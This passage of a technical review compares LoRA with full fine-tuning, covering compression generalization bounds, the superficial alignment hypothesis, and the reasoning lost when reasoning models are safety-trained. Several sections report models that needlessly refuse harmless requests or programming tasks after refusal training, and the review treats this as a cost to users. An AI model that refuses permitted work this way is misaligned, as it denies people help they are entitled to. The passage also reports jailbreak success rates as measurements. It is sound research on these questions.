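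One way to find g is to simplify each weight matrix. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. Its stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of all squared singular values) divided by the square of the largest singular value, and is roughly the number of directions that matter. If a matrix has a stable rank of 4, at most 16 of its singular values can be at least half as large as the largest. If the matrix is 4096 × 4096, dropping the rest reduces the numbers needed to describe it from 16.8 million to at most 131,072.

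Dropping directions introduces errors, which later layers could magnify. Arora and colleagues found that in trained image classifiers, random noise added at one layer tends to fade in later layers, so the networks tolerate more compression than a worst-case analysis suggests. By their estimate, which ignores constant factors, one late layer with 2.36 million weights had only about 23,000 effective parameters. Their estimate for an early layer was more than four times its actual number of weights, so the method could not compress it.

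The theorem covers the compressed network g but not the original f. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bounds to the original network.

Arora and colleagues also allow a "helper string", any information fixed before the training sample is seen. They suggest using a network's random starting weights as the helper string and compressing only the difference between these and the final weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues adapted this idea to fine-tuning. Their helper string consists of the pretrained weights and the random seed that generates the projection. The d trained values then describe the rest of the model exactly, so no approximation is needed, and the bound becomes

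error on new data ≤ error in training + O(√(d/m))

The bound does not include the number of weights in the full model, so a larger model can have a tighter bound if it needs fewer trained values for the same task.

The bound from the formula with explicit constants depends heavily on the amount of data. At 16 bits per value, it allows a gap of up to 56 points for RoBERTa-Large on the paraphrase task MRPC, which takes 207 values and has about 3,700 examples. A bound that loose is useless for a task with two possible answers. The question-matching task QQP takes 774 values but has about 363,000 examples, so its limit is 10.9 points.

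Among the RoBERTa-Base pretraining checkpoints that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher accuracy on new data and a smaller gap between training and evaluation. Better pretraining could both lower the dimension and improve generalization, so the correlation does not establish that low dimension is the cause. Their bound also applies only to models trained inside the random subspace. They left open whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can move anywhere in parameter space, ends up close to such a subspace.

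### Useful bounds for large models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues calculated the first informative generalization bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's top prediction was wrong, but also confining LoRA's values to a random subspace gave an informative one.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to reinforcement learning, where the model samples its answers at random, so the same update can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. They solve this by drawing the random numbers in advance. At each step, they add a separate number to each candidate word's score and take the word with the highest total. Drawing the numbers from the Gumbel distribution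 gives each word exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. Once the prompt and the random numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the update, and the proof still works with a small extra penalty.

They tested the bound on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Training had three stages:

- A "teacher" model learned the task through reinforcement learning with rank-64 LoRA.
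- A "student" model with TinyLoRA wrote its own answers, and the teacher provided a training signal for each word.
- Zhu and colleagues rounded each of the student's trained values to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits.

They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, with 440,000 to 2.5 million training examples for each. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy on new data was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and only 6 to 11 points below the student's own. In three of the four areas, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points, which by the formula corresponds to an update of roughly 6,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely they rounded its values. The guarantee again assumes that the base model had not seen the training questions,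 many of which come from public collections.

These results support short updates but not restricting the training process. The bound depends on the length of the final update, not on the training method that produced it. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave the teacher far more freedom than the student. When they trained the TinyLoRA model directly, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

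Wilson goes further and argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and may be undesirable, favouring instead a flexible model biased towards simple solutions. In one demonstration, Wilson fitted three curves to each of three datasets: a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on every dataset at every sample size. In fine-tuning, the equivalent would be to leave every weight trainable and penalise complicated updates.

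### The shortest program for a task

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a well-known form of the claim that alignment needs little new information. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The hypothesis is hard to test because it does not define knowledge or capabilities.

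Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a number of bits. If θ is the pretrained model and s is a target score on a task, the task's complexity is

C(task, s | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s when it can use θ

The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks would need a very long program on their own but need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python, did not count standard software libraries toward the length, and built the programs in three ways.

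| Route | What the program stores | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Compressed instructions or worked examples | Shortest programs |
| Data | Compressed training examples, on which it then trains the model | Medium-length programs |
| Parameters | The trained values of a LoRA adapter | Longest programs |

Programs in the data route train the model directly, with no adapter to limit the update. The resulting change can be dense and high in rank, yet a few examples and a short script describe it completely. An update can therefore have a short description even when training had many degrees of freedom.

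One of the programs, only 4,358 bits long (about half a kilobyte), raised Olmo3-32B's score on the GSM8K word problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the three models in the study scored above 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Most of each program's length is the script, which takes at least 2,800 bits in programs of this kind.

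Instruction following required much longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured it with IFEval, which uses instructions that can be checked automatically, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. The models reached their best scores with programs of roughly 10 to 25 million bits, or about 1 to 3 megabytes. That is far smaller than the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but much too long for a useful compression bound. With the study's 37,000 training examples, a program of 10 million bits gives a limit of about 970 percentage points on the gap between training and test accuracy. Shorter programs may exist, so instruction following may not need this many bits. IFEval also tests only a small part of alignment, and they did not measure refusal of harmful requests.

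Post-training, the instruction and reasoning training that developers apply after pretraining, greatly shortened the programs needed. Starting from the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best score on GSM8K required a program of 5 million bits, and the best on IFEval required 25 million. Starting from the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. The programs could be shorter because post-training had already put the necessary information into the weights. Part of the effect may come from the training examples for both tests that post-training included.

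Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), argue that the hypothesis underestimates what fine-tuning adds. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, these critics take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little fine-tuning, and they point out that many tasks need much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount needed depends on the target score. A program the size of one image file brings Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, while going much higher might take far more information.

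The reply makes the disagreement measurable, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no maximum program length or minimum score for an adaptation to count as superficial. On GSM8K, the pretrained three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, enough to store every weight. Short programs achieve most of the gain but the rest requires a long one, so both defenders and critics of the hypothesis can cite the result.

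### Abilities outside the fine-tuning data

Compression bounds apply to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. If a model trains on mathematics problems, the bound limits how much worse it will do on new mathematics problems than on the ones it trained on, but it does not cover the model's ability to translate French. The bounds therefore support the hypothesis's first claim, that a new behaviour needs few degrees of freedom, because a very short update that scores well must have captured something general about the task. They do not show whether surplus freedom causes the loss of other abilities, which is the third claim.

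A short update can badly damage a model's abilities outside the task it was trained on. For example, a one-bit update that made the model treat every prompt as a mathematics problem could leave it able to pass any mathematics test but useless for everything else. The number of bits also doesn't limit how far the weights move, and even a large change in the weights can leave old abilities intact.

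A compression bound can apply to abilities the model had before fine-tuning if the training sample includes examples of them. When calculated separately for those examples, the bound limits the difference between the model's performance on them and on new examples of the same tasks. But if fine-tuning has lowered performance on the examples in the sample, the bound only guarantees that performance on new ones will not be much worse. The base model must also not have seen these examples before, so its pretraining text can't be reused.

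Zhu and colleagues offer a second theorem for data from a different distribution. It requires a sample of questions from that distribution, a way to mark the answers, and an update that does not depend on those questions. The formula does not include description length, because with only one update to consider, there is no need to add up probabilities over a list. An ordinary test on unseen questions provides the same guarantee.

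The same method can bound the alignment tax. A developer tests the model on the same old-task questions before and after fine-tuning and records the change on each. An answer can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which doubles the range of outcomes and therefore the margin of error. With 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the true loss is at most 2.4 points more than the measured loss. If the developer uses the same questions to choose among 100 fine-tuned versions, the margin rises to 3.9 points. Neither margin depends on how many weights were trainable.

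## Safety training of reasoning models: low rank against full fine-tuning

The hypothesis's third claim is that surplus freedom causes the loss of capability. Researchers can test this by training two copies of a model on the same data, restricting only one, and then measuring the abilities each had before training. The most direct tests use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Full fine-tuning on refusals can badly damage their reasoning, and low-rank training seems to avoid most of the damage.

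### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the safety tax, the reasoning ability that a reasoning model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as how far reasoning performance falls below that of the model before safety training, or zero if performance has not dropped.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers for five epochs (passes through the data). They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every answer is the same one-line thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a long chain of reasoning comes before the answer. The last column below is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

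| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

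Safety training can also harm reasoning without improving safety. LIMO-32B is another reasoning model built on the same Qwen model. Training on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

All of these experiments used full fine-tuning at a single learning rate, so they don't show whether the number of trainable weights contributed to the loss.

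### Rank-1 safety training

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared low-rank with full fine-tuning for safety training. They first measured the update that full fine-tuning on refusals makes to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In most layers its stable rank, a rough count of the directions in which it acts, was between about 40 and 100. Earlier studies had found that refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's activations (its internal states), so the update seemed to act in far more directions than refusal needs. They conjectured that the unnecessary changes interfere with weights the model uses for reasoning.

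They then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training them on R1's answers. These were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They used DirectRefusal as the training data for both methods. LoRA had a rank of 1 and changed only the MLP layers.

After every epoch, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and on BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. The reasoning tests were AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The model answered each question eight times, and its score was the share of correct answers.

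The results appear in plots without a table of values, but the pattern is clear. Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level. With LoRA, the 14B model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model's scores rose.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman next looked for the smallest update that would work in the 14B model. They plotted a trade-off curve for each setting from its ten epochs. Rank 1 gave the best curve on AIME and one of the best on GPQA. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences between ranks may be noise.

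The results also depended on which matrices and layers were trained. Each MLP layer contains three large matrices. The gate and up projections expand the internal state, and the down projection compresses it again. Training only the up projections worked as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training only the gate or down projections worked less well. Training the up projections in just layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 almost matched training them in every layer, whereas layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 gave worse trade-offs.

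These comparisons count against an explanation based purely on the number of trained values. The three MLP matrices have the same dimensions apart from their orientation, so a rank-1 adapter on any one of them trains the same number of values. The three groups of 16 layers are also equal in size. Even so, the trade-offs differed depending on which part of the model was trained.

Rank 1 may also have been enough partly because the training data was simple. DirectRefusal teaches the model to produce one fixed thought and then refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not train on SafeChain, whose long and varied reasoning might need a higher rank.

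### Learning rates, training steps and needless refusals

LoRA and full fine-tuning both used a learning rate of 0.00005, but this did not make their training conditions equivalent. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Giving each method its own learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered that of full fine-tuning by 0.6. This turned an inconclusive comparison into a tie, with LoRA at 84.5% and full fine-tuning at 84.1%. The experiment measured only how well the models learned the new task, but a learning rate that is too high can also cause forgetting, as the section on output drift explains.

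Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained LoRA for more epochs than full fine-tuning, 10 against 5. Judging by the batch sizes in their appendix, LoRA took four times as many steps on the 7B and 8B models and twice as many on the 14B model, so its better reasoning scores did not come from shorter training. But because they tested only one learning rate and saved no model before the end of the first epoch, they may have missed better settings for full fine-tuning.

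A model can also fail a reasoning test by refusing to answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming tasks. The standard testing software starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushes the model into writing code. They removed that sentence because it hid the refusals and made reasoning models skip their chain of thought.

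*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The reasoning model s1.1-7B refused none of them before safety training and about half after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Full fine-tuning on refusals lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 54.5% to 9.3%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so forgetting the answers would not alone explain such a low score. Mou and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often refused harmless requests.

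Needless refusals harm users and should count toward the safety tax. But they need a different explanation from lost reasoning ability, because a model that refuses a problem may still be able to solve it. LoRA could reduce the tax just by making refusal more selective. Consistent with this, Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests, and more on attempts to trick the model into giving a harmful answer.

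### How full fine-tuning could erase an old skill

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a linear model, which can be solved exactly. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs. Its old task is to copy a to the first output, which it does with a weight w_a = 1. The new task is to copy b to the second output, which requires another weight, w_b, to rise from 0 to 1.

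In the new task's data, b has a typical size of 10. Input a is also present, but only as noise with a typical size of 1, and the correct first output is always zero. The expected squared error on the new task is

100(w_b − 1)² + w_a²

The error starts at 101. Learning the new skill (w_b = 1) reduces it to 1. The remaining error comes from the model still copying the noise in a to the first output. Full fine-tuning can remove this error too by lowering w_a to zero, but that destroys the old skill.

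The two changes affect different inputs and different outputs, so making both takes a rank-2 update. A rank-1 update can make only one, and the best choice is the change that removes 100, which adds the new skill and leaves the old one intact. A rank-2 update has enough freedom to erase the old skill as well.

The general model replaces these weights with a matrix W that turns an input with many entries into an output with many entries. The old task has a correct matrix Θ_old, from which fine-tuning starts, and the new task has a correct matrix Θ_new. The meaningful inputs of the two tasks lie in separate, perpendicular sets of directions. In the new task's data, the meaningful directions have strength s and all others carry weak noise of strength σ. The error on the new task is

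L_new(W) = s²‖W_signal − Θ_new‖² + σ²‖W_rest‖²

where W_signal is the part of W that acts on the new task's meaningful directions, W_rest is the part that acts on all the others, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The old skill lies in W_rest, so the second term penalises the model for keeping it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove three theorems about this model. They scale both tasks so that always answering zero gives an error of C.

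1. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and loses the old one completely: L_new = 0 and L_old ≥ C.
2. LoRA cannot learn a task that needs many more directions than its rank r allows: L_new ≥ C(1 − r/ρ_new), where ρ_new is the stable rank of Θ_new. If ρ_new is 4, for example, LoRA at rank 1 leaves at least 75% of the error.
3. If r is at least r_new, the rank of Θ_new, then LoRA learns the new task almost perfectly and L_old ≤ C(r − r_new)/ρ_old, plus a small term for noise. Here ρ_old is the stable rank of Θ_old.

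The difference r − r_new, called the rank overshoot, is the number of directions LoRA has left after learning the new task, which it uses to erase the old task. The third theorem also requires the new task's signal to be strong enough relative to its noise that learning any part of the new task reduces the error more than erasing any part of the old task.

The damage from each surplus direction depends on how widely the old skill is spread. Losing one direction severely damages a skill that relies mostly on it, while losing three matters little to a skill spread over a hundred. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated old tasks with three different stable ranks. For an overshoot of 3, the bound is as follows.

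| Stable rank of the old task | Calculation | Largest error on the old task, as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 / 1.2 | 250% (no guarantee) |
| 15.5 | 3 / 15.5 | 19.4% |
| 118.5 | 3 / 118.5 | 2.5% |

In the simulations, when the stable rank was 1.2, no LoRA rank let the model learn the new task and keep the old one. At a stable rank of 15.5 only a narrow range of LoRA ranks worked, and at 118.5 a wide range did. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex, which they believe is true of refusal and reasoning.

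### When both tasks use the same outputs

The third theorem needs a condition that Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not state. In their proof, they split an update into a part that acts on the new task's meaningful directions and a part that acts on all other directions, and they take the rank of the whole update to be the sum of the two ranks. This is wrong if both parts write to the same output.

Suppose both tasks in the small example use a single output, so that the old task copies a to it and the new task copies b to it. A rank-1 update can then raise w_b to 1 and lower w_a to 0 at the same time, which erases the old skill. Yet the new task needs rank 1, so the overshoot is zero and the theorem implies almost no damage.

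The theorem holds if the two tasks write to perpendicular sets of output directions. Without that condition, a weaker version is still true. The best update of rank r picks r output directions, installs the new task's matrix there and leaves the old matrix everywhere else. Erasing the old matrix in one output direction adds at most C/ρ_old to the old task's error, so

L_old ≤ C · r/ρ_old

plus the same small term. The total rank has replaced the overshoot. A low rank still protects a complex skill, but directions that the new task needs can now do as much damage as surplus ones. In a language model, refusal and reasoning both pass through the same internal state, so there is no guarantee that they use separate outputs. The linear model therefore supports keeping the rank low more strongly than it supports blaming the surplus.

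### Stopping early

The first theorem describes full fine-tuning run to convergence. Real fine-tuning usually stops much sooner, and the timing matters because learning the new skill and the erasure proceed at very different speeds. Xue and Mirzasoleiman give the formula for each training step but analyse only the end point. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, applies their formula to the earlier steps.

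Each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along a given direction by 1 − 2ηq², where η is the step size and q is the input's strength in that direction. In the small example, the new task's signal has strength 10 and the noise has strength 1. With η = 1/(2 × 10²), the factor for w_b is 0, so the model learns the new skill completely in one step. The factor for w_a is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, so each step erases 1% of what remains of the old skill. After t steps, w_a is 0.99^t and the error on the old task is (1 − 0.99^t)² of its maximum, ignoring noise.

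| Steps | w_a | Error on the new task | Error on the old task, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

After one step, full fine-tuning reaches almost the same weights that rank-1 LoRA reaches at the end of its training. Nearly all of the damage to the old skill comes later, while the model removes the last 1% of its error on the new task. In this model, early stopping protects the old skill about as well as a rank limit does.

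Low rank has a clearer advantage if part of the new skill depends on a weak signal. Suppose the new task also uses a third input of strength 2. At the same step size, full fine-tuning has learned only a third of the part that depends on this input after 10 steps. After 100 steps it has learned 98%, but the error on the old task has reached 40% of its maximum. LoRA at rank 2 could learn both parts of the new task completely. It would also keep the old skill if the tasks use separate outputs.

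Experiments have not yet shown whether early stopping would work as well in real models, but models do learn to refuse quickly. When Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B on only ten examples, its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. In another experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples through 100, 300 and 600. Both results fit the idea that a little training teaches refusal and further training causes most of the loss of reasoning accuracy.

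However, they did not report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, and brief training did not prevent needless refusals. On XSTest, the model answered 52% of the harmless requests after training on ten DirectRefusal examples and 50% after a thousand. A direct test would be to save many checkpoints of the fully fine-tuned model during the first epoch, at several learning rates, and compare each with an equally safe LoRA model.

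### Instruction-tuned models

According to the theory, LoRA should do less well when the old ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions but does not write long chains of thought. They trained it to refuse harmful requests and measured its other abilities with three short language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and these other abilities.

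They argue that this failure supports the theory because instruction following is intuitively less complex than reasoning and so probably has a lower stable rank, but they did not measure either stable rank. They also used a model about five to nine times smaller than the reasoning models and evaluated it on different tests, and either difference could explain the result.

Results from larger instruction-tuned models are evidence against their explanation. Mou and colleagues used SFT to train three such models on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The second column below gives the percentage of successful attacks from WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training. MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10.

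| Model | Successful attacks (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
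| Mistral-7B, before | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA preserved almost all of the instruction-following ability measured by MT-Bench in Qwen and Llama, and most of it in Mistral. The Llama comparison is the most informative because LoRA and full fine-tuning both stopped nearly every attack, but LoRA preserved far more ability. In Qwen and Mistral, about 7% to 8% of attacks still succeeded after LoRA training, so LoRA's lower alignment tax may be partly due to weaker safety training.

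Adding ordinary instructions to the training data is the usual way to protect a model's abilities. When Mou and colleagues did this for Qwen under full fine-tuning, the model still did worse on every test of safety and capability than it did with LoRA on safety data alone. With DPO, LoRA had no such lead. The same two setups let through about the same share of WildJailbreak attacks (29% for LoRA and 30% for full fine-tuning) and had similar MMLU scores (70.2% and 70.5%). LoRA did slightly better on mathematics, and full fine-tuning resisted two other sets of attacks better.

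Rank had a slight effect in these experiments. Where results differed, very small ranks tended to reduce capability more, and very large ranks weakened safety. This does not match the overshoot theory, which predicts that capability falls as rank grows.

LoRA's updates were larger than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, measured by Frobenius norm, so smaller weight changes do not explain why the LoRA models kept their abilities. Mou and colleagues propose that the updates' direction explains it instead. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular. They argue that a nearly perpendicular update interferes less with what the model already does.

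Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a similar but smaller difference in overlap with the original weights, and tested whether it causes LoRA's benefit. If overlap causes the damage, removing it from a LoRA update should improve the trade-off. Penalising overlap during training made little difference. Removing it after training lowered safety, which they corrected by scaling up the rest of the update. The scaled update gave a slightly better trade-off on AIME, GPQA and one of two sets of programming problems, and a slightly worse one on the other. Overlap therefore seems to explain little of LoRA's benefit.

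### Comparisons at similar safety

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used a learning rate five times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. They set the LoRA rank to 16 and mixed one ordinary instruction into the training data for every four safety examples. The two methods produced almost the same level of safety on test questions like those in training.

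| Model | Safe answers, full fine-tuning | Safe answers, LoRA | Capability, full fine-tuning | Capability, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.2% | 87.6% | 0.321 | 0.362 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 92.0% | 0.339 | 0.652 |

Capability is the average score on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, where guessing would score about 0.35. Full fine-tuning reduced all three models to roughly that level. The Gemma models also scored near it with LoRA, so the small capability differences between the two methods mean little for them. The Llama model scored nearly twice as high on capability with LoRA as with full fine-tuning and was almost equally safe, which is strong evidence for LoRA. On harmful requests unlike those in training, all three models were slightly safer with full fine-tuning.

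Wang and colleagues also developed a version of LoRA that starts from safety-related directions found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into interpretable features. On Llama, this raised the share of safe answers from 92.0% to 99.2% and capability from 0.652 to 0.670, with the same number of trained values as ordinary LoRA. As with the up projections, the choice of directions made a difference that was not due to the number of trained values.

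Rank 1 was not enough for this method. On Gemma-2-2B it gave 86.2% safe answers, compared with 96.8% at rank 16 and 92.4% at rank 32. The training data were varied conversations, which may take more directions to learn than DirectRefusal's fixed refusals.

The gap between the methods can also be very small. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B to refuse in several independent ways, while penalising KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. LoRA at rank 128, which trained about 5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, came within about 0.6 points of it on a set of general benchmarks. With the penalty, full fine-tuning lost little capability that LoRA could have preserved.

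Models trained with LoRA refused fewer harmless requests than fully fine-tuned ones, answering 97.2% compared with 95.2% on Llama and 94.4% compared with 86.1% on Gemma. Coalson and Hong suggest that training fewer parameters may limit side effects. The figures appear to weight two sets of requests equally, one of 1,000 ordinary requests and one of 50 that resemble harmful ones. A single answer among the 50 would therefore change the result by one percentage point, and two could account for the whole gain on Llama.

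### Changing the data instead of the rank

If excess trainable capacity were the only cause of the safety tax, changing the training data during full fine-tuning would not reduce it. Xie and colleagues tried this with s1.1-7B. They suspected that the tax comes from training a model on text unlike its own, since safety examples usually come from other models or from people. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

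| Training of s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal | Average reasoning | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, original data | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, rewritten data | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| LoRA at rank 16, original data | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| LoRA at rank 16, rewritten data | 59.2 | 98.7 |

Rewriting the data reduced the tax under full fine-tuning from 39.3 points to 9.1, but also lowered safety by 3.2 points. More than three quarters of the tax therefore depended on the wording of the examples. The benefit was 21.2 points on the R1-ACT dataset, which trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful, but only 3.4 on STAR-1, whose examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies.

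These results do not rule out that excess fine-tuning capacity contributes to the alignment tax. The original examples may do more damage because they change the weights in more directions, and a rank limit would block some of those changes. Xie and colleagues did not measure the rank of the updates.

After LoRA training on the original data, the model kept all of its reasoning ability, but it scored exactly the same as before safety training on all three safety tests in the average, so it had apparently learned nothing about safety. Rank is unlikely to be the reason, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught other models to refuse with the same dataset at rank 1, using a learning rate five times higher.

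On the rewritten data, LoRA produced the best result in the table, with high safety and no loss of reasoning. Full fine-tuning on the same data still lost 9.1 points, so low rank may offer some protection even when the examples suit the model. But LoRA again used one fifth of the learning rate, and it trained for 15 epochs instead of 5, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rank from the effects of learning rate and training length.

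## Instruction tuning: does low rank forget less at equal learning?

Refusal training is a narrow case, and many of the comparisons above used only one learning rate per method. Researchers have studied forgetting in more detail in instruction tuning, a form of SFT in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. In these experiments, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it often learns less too. It may therefore forget less at equal learning, or it may forget less only because it learns less.

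Most of the evidence comes from domain training in programming or mathematics, which is only a stand-in for alignment training. Learning to program may require more new information than learning to follow instructions or refuse requests, and it may damage different abilities.

### Code and mathematics

Most later work builds on the comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-7B on four datasets. Two were for instruction tuning, one with about 110,000 programming questions and answers and the other with 395,000 mathematics problems and solutions. The other two were for continued pretraining, in which the model predicts raw text. Training used up to 20 billion tokens from each, one consisting of Python code and the other of mathematical web pages.

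They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For each method, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one with the best new-task score. They measured learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics. They measured forgetting with the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 0.33. A higher average means less forgetting.

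After 16 epochs on the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on old abilities, while LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.509. In mathematics the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256. But these scores come from the ends of the runs, when the methods had not learned equally well, and LoRA at rank 64 never matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval. The table pairs LoRA at rank 256 with a full fine-tuning run that had a similar new-task score.

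| Training | LoRA, new task | LoRA, old abilities | Full, new task | Full, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning (LoRA 4 epochs, full 8) | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Code, continued pretraining (LoRA 20 billion tokens, full 4 billion) | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning (LoRA 4 epochs, full 2) | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining (LoRA 16 billion tokens, full 4 billion) | 0.203 | 0.620 | 0.224 | 0.629 |

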